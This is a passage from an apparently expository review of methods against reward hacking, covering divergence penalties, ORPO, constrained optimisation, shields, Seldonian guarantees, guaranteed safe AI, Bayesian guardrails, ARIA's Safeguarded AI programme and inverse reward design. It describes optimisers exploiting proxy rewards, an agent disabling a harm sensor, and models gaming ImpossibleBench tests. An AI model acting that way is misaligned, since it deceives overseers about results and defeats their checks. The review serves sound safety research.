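With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in score remains. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, the extra score brings no real benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, meaning only that the true reward ends up no better than the base policy's. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β raises the true reward without limit.

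The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which might still raise the true reward. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. A model under such a limit can raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. It may also let its other answers get worse, which would leave more of the allowed divergence for the exploits.

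They also searched for exploits in a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This result, and the fact that scores for ordinary text were roughly normally distributed, suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical threat to that reward model. It could be a threat to a system rewarded with its trading profits, because financial returns often have heavy tails.

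A developer can prevent unlimited gains from exploits by capping the score of each answer. With a cap of 10, an exploit in 1 per cent of answers adds only about 0.1 to the average score. Capping the average instead would still let a few extreme answers raise it. A cap on each answer can still reward exploits that work often.

### Chi-squared divergence and correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, recommends a different measure of distance, based on a different, two-part definition of reward hacking.

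- A reward function counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

A reward that is the opposite of the true one therefore doesn't count as a proxy. Unlike the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this one also allows the proxy and the true reward to rank some policies differently, as long as training on the proxy still does better than the base policy. In ordinary human driving, for example, high average speed goes with short journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow. The correlation breaks down when cars stop indefinitely on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do.

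The recommended measure is the *chi-squared divergence*, or χ², the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. Without the logarithm, large increases in probability raise the divergence far more. To compare the measures, suppose a designer sets each limit just loose enough to allow every quantiliser with q = 0.01. The trading program's maximum probability of causing the crash under each limit is then as follows.

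| Limit | Highest crash rate |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely as under the base | 1 in 10,000 |
| χ² of at most 99 | 1 in 100 |
| KL of at most 4.6 | 38 in 100 |

A chi-squared limit also prevents the unlimited gains in the heavy-tailed example. The policies in that table have chi-squared divergences of about 10, 100 and 1,000, so a fixed limit soon excludes them. (This works because the scores have a finite variance, which some even heavier tails do not.)

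Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward. If each gain is measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²).

The policy is certain to beat the base if the expression in brackets is positive. A stronger correlation lets the policy move further from the base. With normally distributed scores, selecting the top half of the base policy's actions requires a correlation above 0.60, selecting the top tenth requires one above 0.81, and selecting the top hundredth requires one above 0.96.

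The divergence in this bound compares visit counts, whereas developers normally compare the probabilities of the actions in each state. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but over many steps, small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step eventually took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that, in general, almost any penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee an improvement. A quantiliser that chooses each action separately has the same weakness.

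Visit counts are hard to compare directly, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the divergence. They tested this method, which they call *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO), in five environments, including three from Pan and colleagues. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs; higher is better.

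| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

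Every policy did worse than the base policy when optimised without a limit, but better with the chi-squared penalty on visit counts. The penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement in the traffic and blood sugar tasks, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic task, where the proxy leaves out political cost.

Most of the advantage seems to come from comparing visit counts. A KL penalty on visit counts scored −48.9 for blood sugar, almost as good as the chi-squared penalty, and one version of it beat all the other penalties for the epidemic. On the chatbot, where comparing visit counts makes no difference, chi-squared's lead over KL was smaller than the variation between training runs.

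These results are probably better than a developer could expect, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward. They also swapped the roles of the rewards in the blood sugar problem. Pan and colleagues had treated cost as the true goal, but here it is the patient's health, which is easier to defend.

### Training against every correlated proxy

ORPO trains on a single proxy and subtracts a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that the true reward could be. They consider every reward function with correlation r to the proxy under the base policy. For any policy, the worst of these gives a true gain of

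r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²),

where G is the proxy gain and both rewards are again in standard deviations.

The formula has a geometric explanation. The policy has moved a distance of √χ² from the base. The part of this movement in the proxy's direction has length G, so by Pythagoras's theorem the part at right angles to it has length √(χ² − G²). The true reward also has two parts, one of size r in the proxy's direction and one of size √(1 − r²) in an unknown direction at right angles to it. In the worst case, that unknown direction is exactly opposite to the part of the policy's movement at right angles to the proxy.

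Karwowski and colleagues' angle appears here in another form, because a correlation r is the cosine of an angle. For example, a correlation of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees. The sine of the angle is √(1 − r²), and the policy is certain to beat the base when G/√χ² is greater than that sine. This condition is the earlier stopping rule applied to the whole distance from the base instead of to the next step.

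ORPO's bound becomes positive at the same point as the new formula, so the new formula does not identify any additional policies as safe improvements, but it does estimate the worst case more accurately. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 9, ORPO's bound guarantees a true gain of 0.88, and the new formula guarantees 1.01. Training can therefore better balance gaining reward against staying close to the base.

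A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and journey time. This excludes implausible rewards, and the worst-case weights show the designer which features the policy neglects.

Liu and colleagues tested the first version in the same five environments. They left the second version out of the blood sugar and chatbot comparisons, where the rewards depend on a single feature. They report better worst-case rewards than ORPO and a broadly similar true reward. The worst-case result is not surprising, since the new method trains for it. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly chosen sets of feature weights at each level of correlation in the traffic and epidemic problems. The first version had the highest average reward and the lowest variation across a wide range of correlations. The version with known features lost some of its advantage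 when the true reward depended on features left out of training.

Part of ORPO's weakness came from the network that estimates the divergence. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly, ORPO's worst-case results improved and its policies spent less time in situations that the base policy never visits.

The worst-case figures from Liu and colleagues exclude runs in which the policy enters situations that the base never visits, because the worst possible reward there has no lower limit. They reported separately how often such situations occurred. A good worst-case score therefore doesn't cover the most unfamiliar behaviour, where reward hacking is most likely.

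### What each method needs and what it costs

| Method | What the designer must know | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | A threshold | Any score above the threshold, with no guarantee in return |
| Quantiliser | A base distribution that rarely does harm | Good plans that the base almost never includes |
| Early stopping | The largest possible angle between proxy and true reward | 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average |
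| KL penalty on actions | A base policy, and that errors have light tails | Nearly all the possible gain in the epidemic and blood sugar tests |
| Chi-squared penalty on visit counts | A base policy and the proxy's correlation with the true reward | About 15 per cent of the possible gain in traffic and blood sugar, 89 per cent in the epidemic |
| Training against the worst correlated reward | The same as for the chi-squared penalty | True reward similar to ORPO's |

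The correlation is easier to measure than the angle because it depends only on the base policy's behaviour, whereas the angle depends equally on every state and action, including ones nobody has seen. People can therefore estimate the correlation by judging a sample of ordinary actions, without letting the system do anything unusual. Liu and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar.

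If the data are well behaved, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a margin of error of about 0.02 with a sample of only 400 judged actions. That precision is enough to justify selecting the top tenth of actions, but not the top hundredth.

A rare disaster can make the estimated correlation badly wrong. Suppose one ordinary action in a million causes a loss of 10,000 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the true reward among all the other actions. A sample of 400 actions will almost certainly contain no such action and still show a correlation of 0.9. The real correlation, with the disaster included, is about 0.09, because the disaster accounts for nearly all the variation in the true reward. The guarantee for selecting the top tenth then no longer applies.

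A quantiliser doesn't depend on this estimate. The base policy loses an average of 0.01 per action to the disaster, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 loses an average of at most 1. If the scores and the other outcomes are normally distributed, selecting the top hundredth gains about 2.4, so the quantiliser still does better than the base policy. With q = 0.0001, the gain rises to about 3.6, but the limit on the average loss rises to 100.

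## Constraining behaviour and proving that the constraint holds

Quantilisers and divergence penalties limit how far a system moves from familiar behaviour, without requiring designers to specify which harms to avoid. Designers can also directly limit any harm they can define and measure.

### A cap on expected cost

In a *constrained decision problem*, the system has a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep below a cap. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the cap, the problem is to

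maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The designer has to decide how much cost is acceptable, but not how much reward a unit of cost is worth.

Training usually turns the cap into a penalty of adjustable strength. The policy maximises

J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is zero or more. Training raises λ while the cost is above the cap and lowers it when the cost is below.

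Suppose a delivery robot earns 12x − x² a day by working x hours on busy pavements. Each hour causes 1 unit of nuisance to pedestrians, and the cap is 4 units a day. With a penalty of λ per unit of nuisance, the robot does best by working 6 − λ/2 hours. After each round, training adds the nuisance in excess of the cap to λ.

| Round | λ | Hours worked | Nuisance above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
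| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 0.25 |

Both λ and the hours approach 4, and the robot's earnings fall from 36 to 32. If the robot's pay then doubles, further training raises λ to 8 and it still works 4 hours. A fixed penalty of 4 would instead let it work 5 hours, for the same reason that a fixed penalty failed to keep the reactor cool when the price of its product doubled.

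The robot exceeds the cap in every round shown in the table. This is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous if the robot learns among real pedestrians.

### Rare and severe costs

A cap on expected cost does not distinguish between a small harm that is certain and a large one that is unlikely if both have the same expected cost. The three plans below all have an expected cost of 1, so they all meet a cap of 1.

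| Plan | Chance of a cost above 10 | Average cost in the worst 1% of cases | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost of 1 every time | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 1% chance of a cost of 100 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| A 0.01% chance of a cost of 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 |

If the harm is scuffed paint under the first plan and a death under the third, most designers would want to allow only the first. But a system that maximises reward will choose whichever plan earns the most. Training may also treat the third plan as harmless, because there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 trial runs of it would cause no harm.

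A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad outcome. For example, a designer could require that the chance of a cost above 10 be at most 0.1 per cent. This constraint excludes the second plan but allows the third, because it limits how often the cost passes 10 and not how far. A system under such a constraint can gain by swapping moderately rare accidents for rarer and much worse ones.

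A *worst-case constraint* requires the cost to stay within the limit in every possible case. With a limit of 10, only the first plan passes. Deciding which cases count as possible is difficult. If the designer includes a meteor strike, no plan passes, and if the designer leaves out black ice, the guarantee does not apply on an icy road.

Designers can also cap the average cost in the worst 1 per cent of cases, an average that financial analysts call *conditional value at risk*. A cap of 10 excludes the second and third plans without requiring certainty about everything. However, it requires accurate estimates of rare costs, which are the hardest to get.

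### Shields and barrier functions

If designers know how a system's actions change its surroundings, they can check each action before the system takes it. For example, a car travelling at v m/s that can brake at b m/s² needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s². The car is in its safe set as long as the clear road ahead is at least as long as its stopping distance.

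A *shield* is a separate program that predicts where each proposed action would lead and overrides any that would take the car out of the safe set. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres behind a stationary lorry, and the driving program proposes an action for the next second.

| Proposed action | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
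| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 39 m | 22 m/s | 48.4 m | Override |
| Hold speed | 40 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | Allow |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 42.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | Allow |

If the car holds its speed, the shield will allow only full braking in the following second. After that second of braking, the car is moving at 15 m/s with 22.5 metres left, which is again exactly enough to stop. From every state in the safe set, at least one action keeps the car in the set, so the shield always has an action it can allow.

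This shield waits until the last moment and then brakes hard. A *barrier function* can make the car slow down gradually. It measures how much room is left, here

h = distance − v²/2b,

and the controller must not let h shrink faster than a chosen rate κ times h. The closer the car is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach it. For this car, the rule works out as

acceleration ≤ b × (κh/v − 1).

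With κ = 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s may hold its speed when it is 80 metres from the lorry, but at 60 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. At 40 metres, h is zero and the car must brake fully. If the driving program outputs an acceleration that is too high, the controller replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the rule.

Neither method depends on the driving program's objective or on how engineers trained it. Even if ramming the lorry would earn the program a higher score, the program cannot do it. Engineers can also use a shield to prevent crashes during training.

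The guarantee depends on the designers knowing how hard the car can brake, how quickly the brakes respond, how far away the lorry is and whether it might reverse. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a shield that waits until the car is 40 metres from the lorry before braking will let it hit the lorry at about 9 m/s. On a dry road, if the brakes respond half a second late, the car will hit at 10 m/s. Designers can assume the worst plausible braking, but a shield built for 3 m/s² needs 67 metres to stop the car from the same speed, so the car must leave larger gaps even on dry roads.

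A shield also prevents only the harm its designers specified. A braking shield would have allowed the cars in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation to stay stopped on the slip road.

### Guarantees from data

Designers often have records of a system's behaviour but no equation for it. *Seldonian algorithms*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019 and named after a mathematician in Isaac Asimov's novels, use such records to limit the chance of returning an unsafe result. The user supplies a function g that is above zero when a result behaves unacceptably, and an accepted failure rate δ. The algorithm must satisfy

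P(g(result) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

1. The algorithm divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to be acceptable.
3. It uses the second part to calculate a cautious upper estimate of g for that candidate.
4. It returns the candidate if the estimate is zero or below. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Suppose a hospital wants a program that reads scans and misses at most 5 per cent of tumours, and it accepts a δ of 5 per cent. The candidate misses 3 per cent of the tumours in n scans that the algorithm held back. A standard upper estimate of the true rate is

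3% + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 scans the estimate is 6.9 per cent, so the algorithm returns no solution, even though the program may well be good enough. With 10,000 scans the estimate is 4.2 per cent and the program passes.

Unlike ordinary training, which always produces a policy, this method can return nothing, in which case the hospital needs another way to read its scans. The guarantee also applies to the algorithm's behaviour over many possible datasets, not to each program it returns. If every candidate is unsafe, the algorithm will usually return nothing, but any program it does return will be unsafe.

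Developers can also undo the guarantee by testing candidates until one passes. If they test 20 borderline unsafe candidates, each on fresh data and with a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Repeated testing puts optimisation pressure on the test and selects for unsafe candidates that pass by mistake.

Testing a policy that acts on the world is harder because the records come from an older policy. Researchers can give more weight to records in which the older policy acted as the new one would. If the new policy behaves very differently, a handful of records carry most of the weight, and the estimate is too uncertain for the policy to pass. In either case, the guarantee holds only if future conditions resemble those in the data.

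### Guaranteed safe AI

An advanced AI system may act in conditions that nobody has recorded, partly because its own actions create them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in such a system. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day. They propose requiring developers of the most dangerous systems to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, which would need three components.

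- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the car behind the lorry, the world model contains the equations of motion and a range of possible braking strengths, and the specification is that the car never touches the lorry. The verifier proves that the shield keeps the car in its safe set for every braking strength in the range. This proof holds whatever the driving program proposes, so nobody has to understand the program.

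The proposal covers a range of methods, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Component | A weak version | A stronger version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
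| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | A logical formula in which neural networks define some concepts | Everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated tests that would eventually cover every input | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count a verifier as strong only if, after a limited time, it can at least report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Tests that would cover everything only if they ran forever don't meet that standard.

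#### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a formula for harm will often be a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to the specification too.

Their best reply is that designers can often specify safety for a whole system even when they cannot specify it for the parts. For example, engineers can write a formula for a car not hitting anything, although nobody can write one for correctly recognising a pedestrian in a picture. Designers can also start with machines that have simple specifications, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

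They also require specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy one completely. Once it has, it gains nothing by going further. But the system may still be maximising a separate objective, which can push it towards any gap the specification leaves.

The paper's examples show that some specifications are harder to write than others. For a program that translates computer code, the specification requires the new code to do the same as the old and to have none of a list of known security flaws. For a medical adviser, it requires the system to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, which only restates what the designers want.

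#### When the world model is wrong

A proof about a model says nothing about the respects in which the model differs from the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that designers can include the error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. A guarantee over many steps therefore needs an extremely accurate model, and somebody has to establish the value of ε.

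Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. A world model can list many things a person might do without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever of them the person does. A careful shield treats braking strength the same way. This approach avoids false precision, but if the list is long enough to be realistic, the verifier may approve few useful actions.

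Their boldest reply is that any AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. The argument is weaker than it sounds because a dangerous system only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every action it approves. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

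They argue more convincingly that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them. They also recommend monitoring the assumptions while the system runs. If a car detects that its brakes are weaker than the model assumes, a simpler backup controller can stop it. Developers can also shorten the period each guarantee covers and require the system to pass verification again before it continues.

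### A bound on the probability of harm

Designers can use many world models instead of one and track how plausible each is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which model, or *theory*, is true. Each theory begins with a probability, and Bayes' rule raises or lowers it as evidence arrives. Before the system acts, a guardrail estimates the risk and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

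Suppose a car must decide whether to overtake, and has three theories about the road.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of a crash if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.1% |
| Damp | 9.9% | 1% |
| Icy | 0.1% | 90% |

The average chance of a crash, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.28 per cent. A guardrail that blocked risks above 2 per cent would therefore let the car overtake, even though the risk is 90 per cent if the road is icy.

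Bengio and colleagues propose using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.01, the guardrail drops the icy theory, puts the risk at 1 per cent and allows the manoeuvre. Lowering α to 0.0004 makes it keep the icy theory, so it puts the risk at 90 per cent and blocks the manoeuvre.

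The guarantee requires

α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory),

where δ is an accepted chance of failure. The true theory then stays among the plausible ones at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, and as long as it does, the guardrail never underestimates the risk. If the icy theory began at 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.0005.

The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's probability does not rise on average, even though misleading evidence can make the theory look less probable. The reciprocal therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing 20-fold. In the example, a true theory that starts at 1 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below 0.05 per cent.

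Designers do not know which theory is true, so they must choose α to suit the least likely theory they want to cover. If that theory has a prior probability of one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005. At that level, almost any theory that predicts harm can block an action unless the evidence has all but ruled it out. The guarantee does not apply if the true theory is not among those considered.

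Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where a program chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the run, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. In between, it did slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others than a guardrail that used the simple average. The experiment confirms the trade-off but gives little reason to prefer the new method in practice.

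As with quantilisers, small risks added up over repeated choices. Even a guardrail that used the true theory let many runs end in explosions when it allowed a risk of up to 10 per cent per choice. A program that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

#### Tampering with the record of harm

The most useful result for reward hacking concerns a system that could interfere with how people record harm. One theory is that a warning light means somebody has been hurt, and another is that it means only that a sensor has registered an injury. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so no evidence can separate them. If the system disables the sensor, later evidence will favour the second theory, and the system will seem to have found a harmless way to behave.

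A guardrail with a small enough α is very likely to keep both theories while the sensor works. If the first theory counts disabling the sensor as harmful, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to disable it. A system trained to avoid recorded harm lacks this protection because no one has yet seen an example.

The calculation assumes exact probabilities, which a computer cannot work out for realistic sets of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate them. An agent that searches for high rewards could then find actions whose risk the network underestimates, as agents do with any imperfect measure. The researchers list this as an open problem, and they also leave open how to supply the evidence about harm. However, the theories can include several readings of an ambiguous rule, so the guardrail does not have to rely on a single reading.

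### How hard verification is

A good specification and a good world model are useless if nobody can check the system against them. The sound result in *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is about how difficult this checking is. It is much narrower than the paper's claim to prove, by five independent routes, that highly capable AI cannot be made safe.

Any logical formula with m yes-or-no inputs can be turned into a policy that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. The policy is then perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of inputs. Checking whether a formula is always true is a *coNP-complete* problem, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. So no known method can quickly verify every policy. The same applies if the verifier may tolerate a failure rate below 1 in 2^m, which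 is about one in a billion for 30 inputs.

The result concerns the policies that are hardest to verify. Yao justifies this focus by arguing that a powerful optimiser seeks out the situations in which a system fails. That is a good reason to check a system in its worst situations, but verification is hard here because it has to cover the worst systems, and engineers can choose which systems to build. They can prove that a braking shield works without analysing the network it constrains. The result does suggest that they should not count on verifying an arbitrary large network directly.

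Several of the other proofs contain errors.

- One theorem states that safe policies occupy zero volume among all possible settings of a network, so that training could never find one. But the proof itself assumes that the safety margin changes continuously with the settings. If a policy has some margin to spare, every sufficiently similar policy is also safe, and together they fill a positive volume. In the paper's own experiment, 0.372 per cent of 50,000 random policies met its safety threshold, which is about 186 of them.
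- Another theorem extends the impossibility from perfect safety to small failure rates. Its proof treats every policy that meets a loose standard as also meeting a stricter one, which is the wrong way round.
- A third describes a hidden flaw that supposedly nobody could detect. The flaw causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it only once in about a thousand attempts.
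- A fourth concludes that training will never reach the safe policies, but it assumes this as one of its axioms.

The paper therefore gives no good reason to think that safe AI is impossible. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that proving even simple properties of ordinary software still takes a great deal of specialist work. They hope to hand that work to AI, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. A program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, so people can trust the result without trusting the system that found it.

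They also think that a proof-finding system could be fairly safe to train. It would need to know only mathematics and computer science, and it could act only by proposing steps to a proof checker. Once developers have the specifications and the tools, each new system should take less effort to verify than the first.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas in the literature reviewed here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple originally directed. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were starting work in April 2025 on quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical uses. The programme has since changed direction twice.

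In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put the £18 million set aside for the team into software tools for modelling and proof instead.

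ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI. This relied on developers possibly not releasing high-risk models openly, an assumption the agency now considers false. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The earlier projects on physical systems will continue until their scheduled end.

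The programme has also become more modest about policy. In *Safeguarded AI*, its thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that governments are now less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. The programme, which ends in late 2027, will instead try to make society more resilient to AI. These changes don't show that the mathematics fails, but they do show that its leading supporters no longer expect it to govern the most capable general-purpose systems soon.

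The narrower aim has a precedent. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real machines, among them a helicopter with people on board. But Ammann notes that formal proof has historically scaled badly to larger systems. AI agents can now write software much faster than people can verify it, so the current programme's bet is that agents can write the proofs as well.

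That bet relies partly on *certificates*, mathematical objects, such as barrier functions, that are hard to find but easy to check. Engineers could write the car's barrier function by hand, but for a neural network that controls a power grid, they might have to train a second network to find one. A small, trusted program would then check that the certificate satisfies the required inequalities, so nobody would rely on a bad one.

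Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is also much harder to reward-hack than a set of tests. An agent can pass tests by recognising them and returning the expected answers, as some models did in ImpossibleBench, whereas a proof must cover every input. But the agent can still exploit gaps in the specification it has to prove its program meets. If a specification requires a sorting program's output to be in order, but not to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

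Ammann accepts that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The programme is funding tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to human reviewers. Some of those tools will rely on AI too, and one of her unanswered questions is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

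## Treating the stated objective as evidence of intent

People leave gaps in specifications as well as in objectives, so a system could treat what its designer wrote as evidence of the intent rather than a definition of it. For example, a house guest who reads a note saying "help yourself to anything in the fridge" knows the host meant food and leaves the insulin alone.

### Inverse reward design

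*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a calculation. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and avoiding grass where possible. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not cover. If it optimises that reward as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

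The calculation assumes that a designer tends to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the situations she has in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training).

Here β describes how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the proxy which true rewards would have made it a sensible choice.

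This simplified version uses invented numbers. In training, the robot can follow a dirt path or take a shorter route over grass. Alice can penalise grass, so that the robot takes the path, or ignore it, so that the robot crosses the grass. She penalises it. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses about what she wants, and β is 1.

| What Alice wants | Value of the path | Value of the grass route | Chance that she penalises grass | Probability once she has |
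|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep off the grass | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Grass doesn't matter | 0 | 2 | 12% | 12% |

Suppose Alice is equally likely to value crossing lava at −10, 0 or 10. The training environment had no lava, so she would have written the same reward in all three cases. Her reward is therefore no evidence of how she values crossing lava, and the three possibilities stay equally likely.

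The robot now has to choose between a short route across lava and a longer one around it.

| Plan | Lava costs 10 | Lava makes no difference | Lava is worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | −5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Go round | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that maximised the average would cross, just as if it were certain that lava made no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the plan with the best worst case, so it goes round. (Liu and colleagues' training against correlated proxies also prepares for the worst plausible reward, but uses a correlation to decide which rewards are plausible.)

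In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. The method also prevented a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors had always matched in training, but on some new squares one indicated the target and the other indicated grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors indicated. In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector and had only 50 numbers describing each square. It still did better than the literal robot, but both did worse when Alice's reward relied on a program that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target.

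Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if nobody had mentioned gold. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and assumes that designers' mistakes are not systematic. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key improvement.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an ongoing interaction between a person and a robot, now often called an *assistance game*. The person knows a parameter θ that describes what they want, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. Both observe each other's actions and receive the person's true reward. Because they share this reward, both can gain from the person teaching the robot about θ.

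In one example, a person makes two items and then a robot makes more. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first.

Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each item, worth 1 in total, a robot that expects to be taught infers that θ is close to 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. A robot that assumes people always act as if they were alone would misread this teaching.

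These games are hard to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help build structures in Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a test with a model of a human player, the assistant itself completed about 27 per cent of the goal structure.

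### Why uncertainty gives a reason to defer

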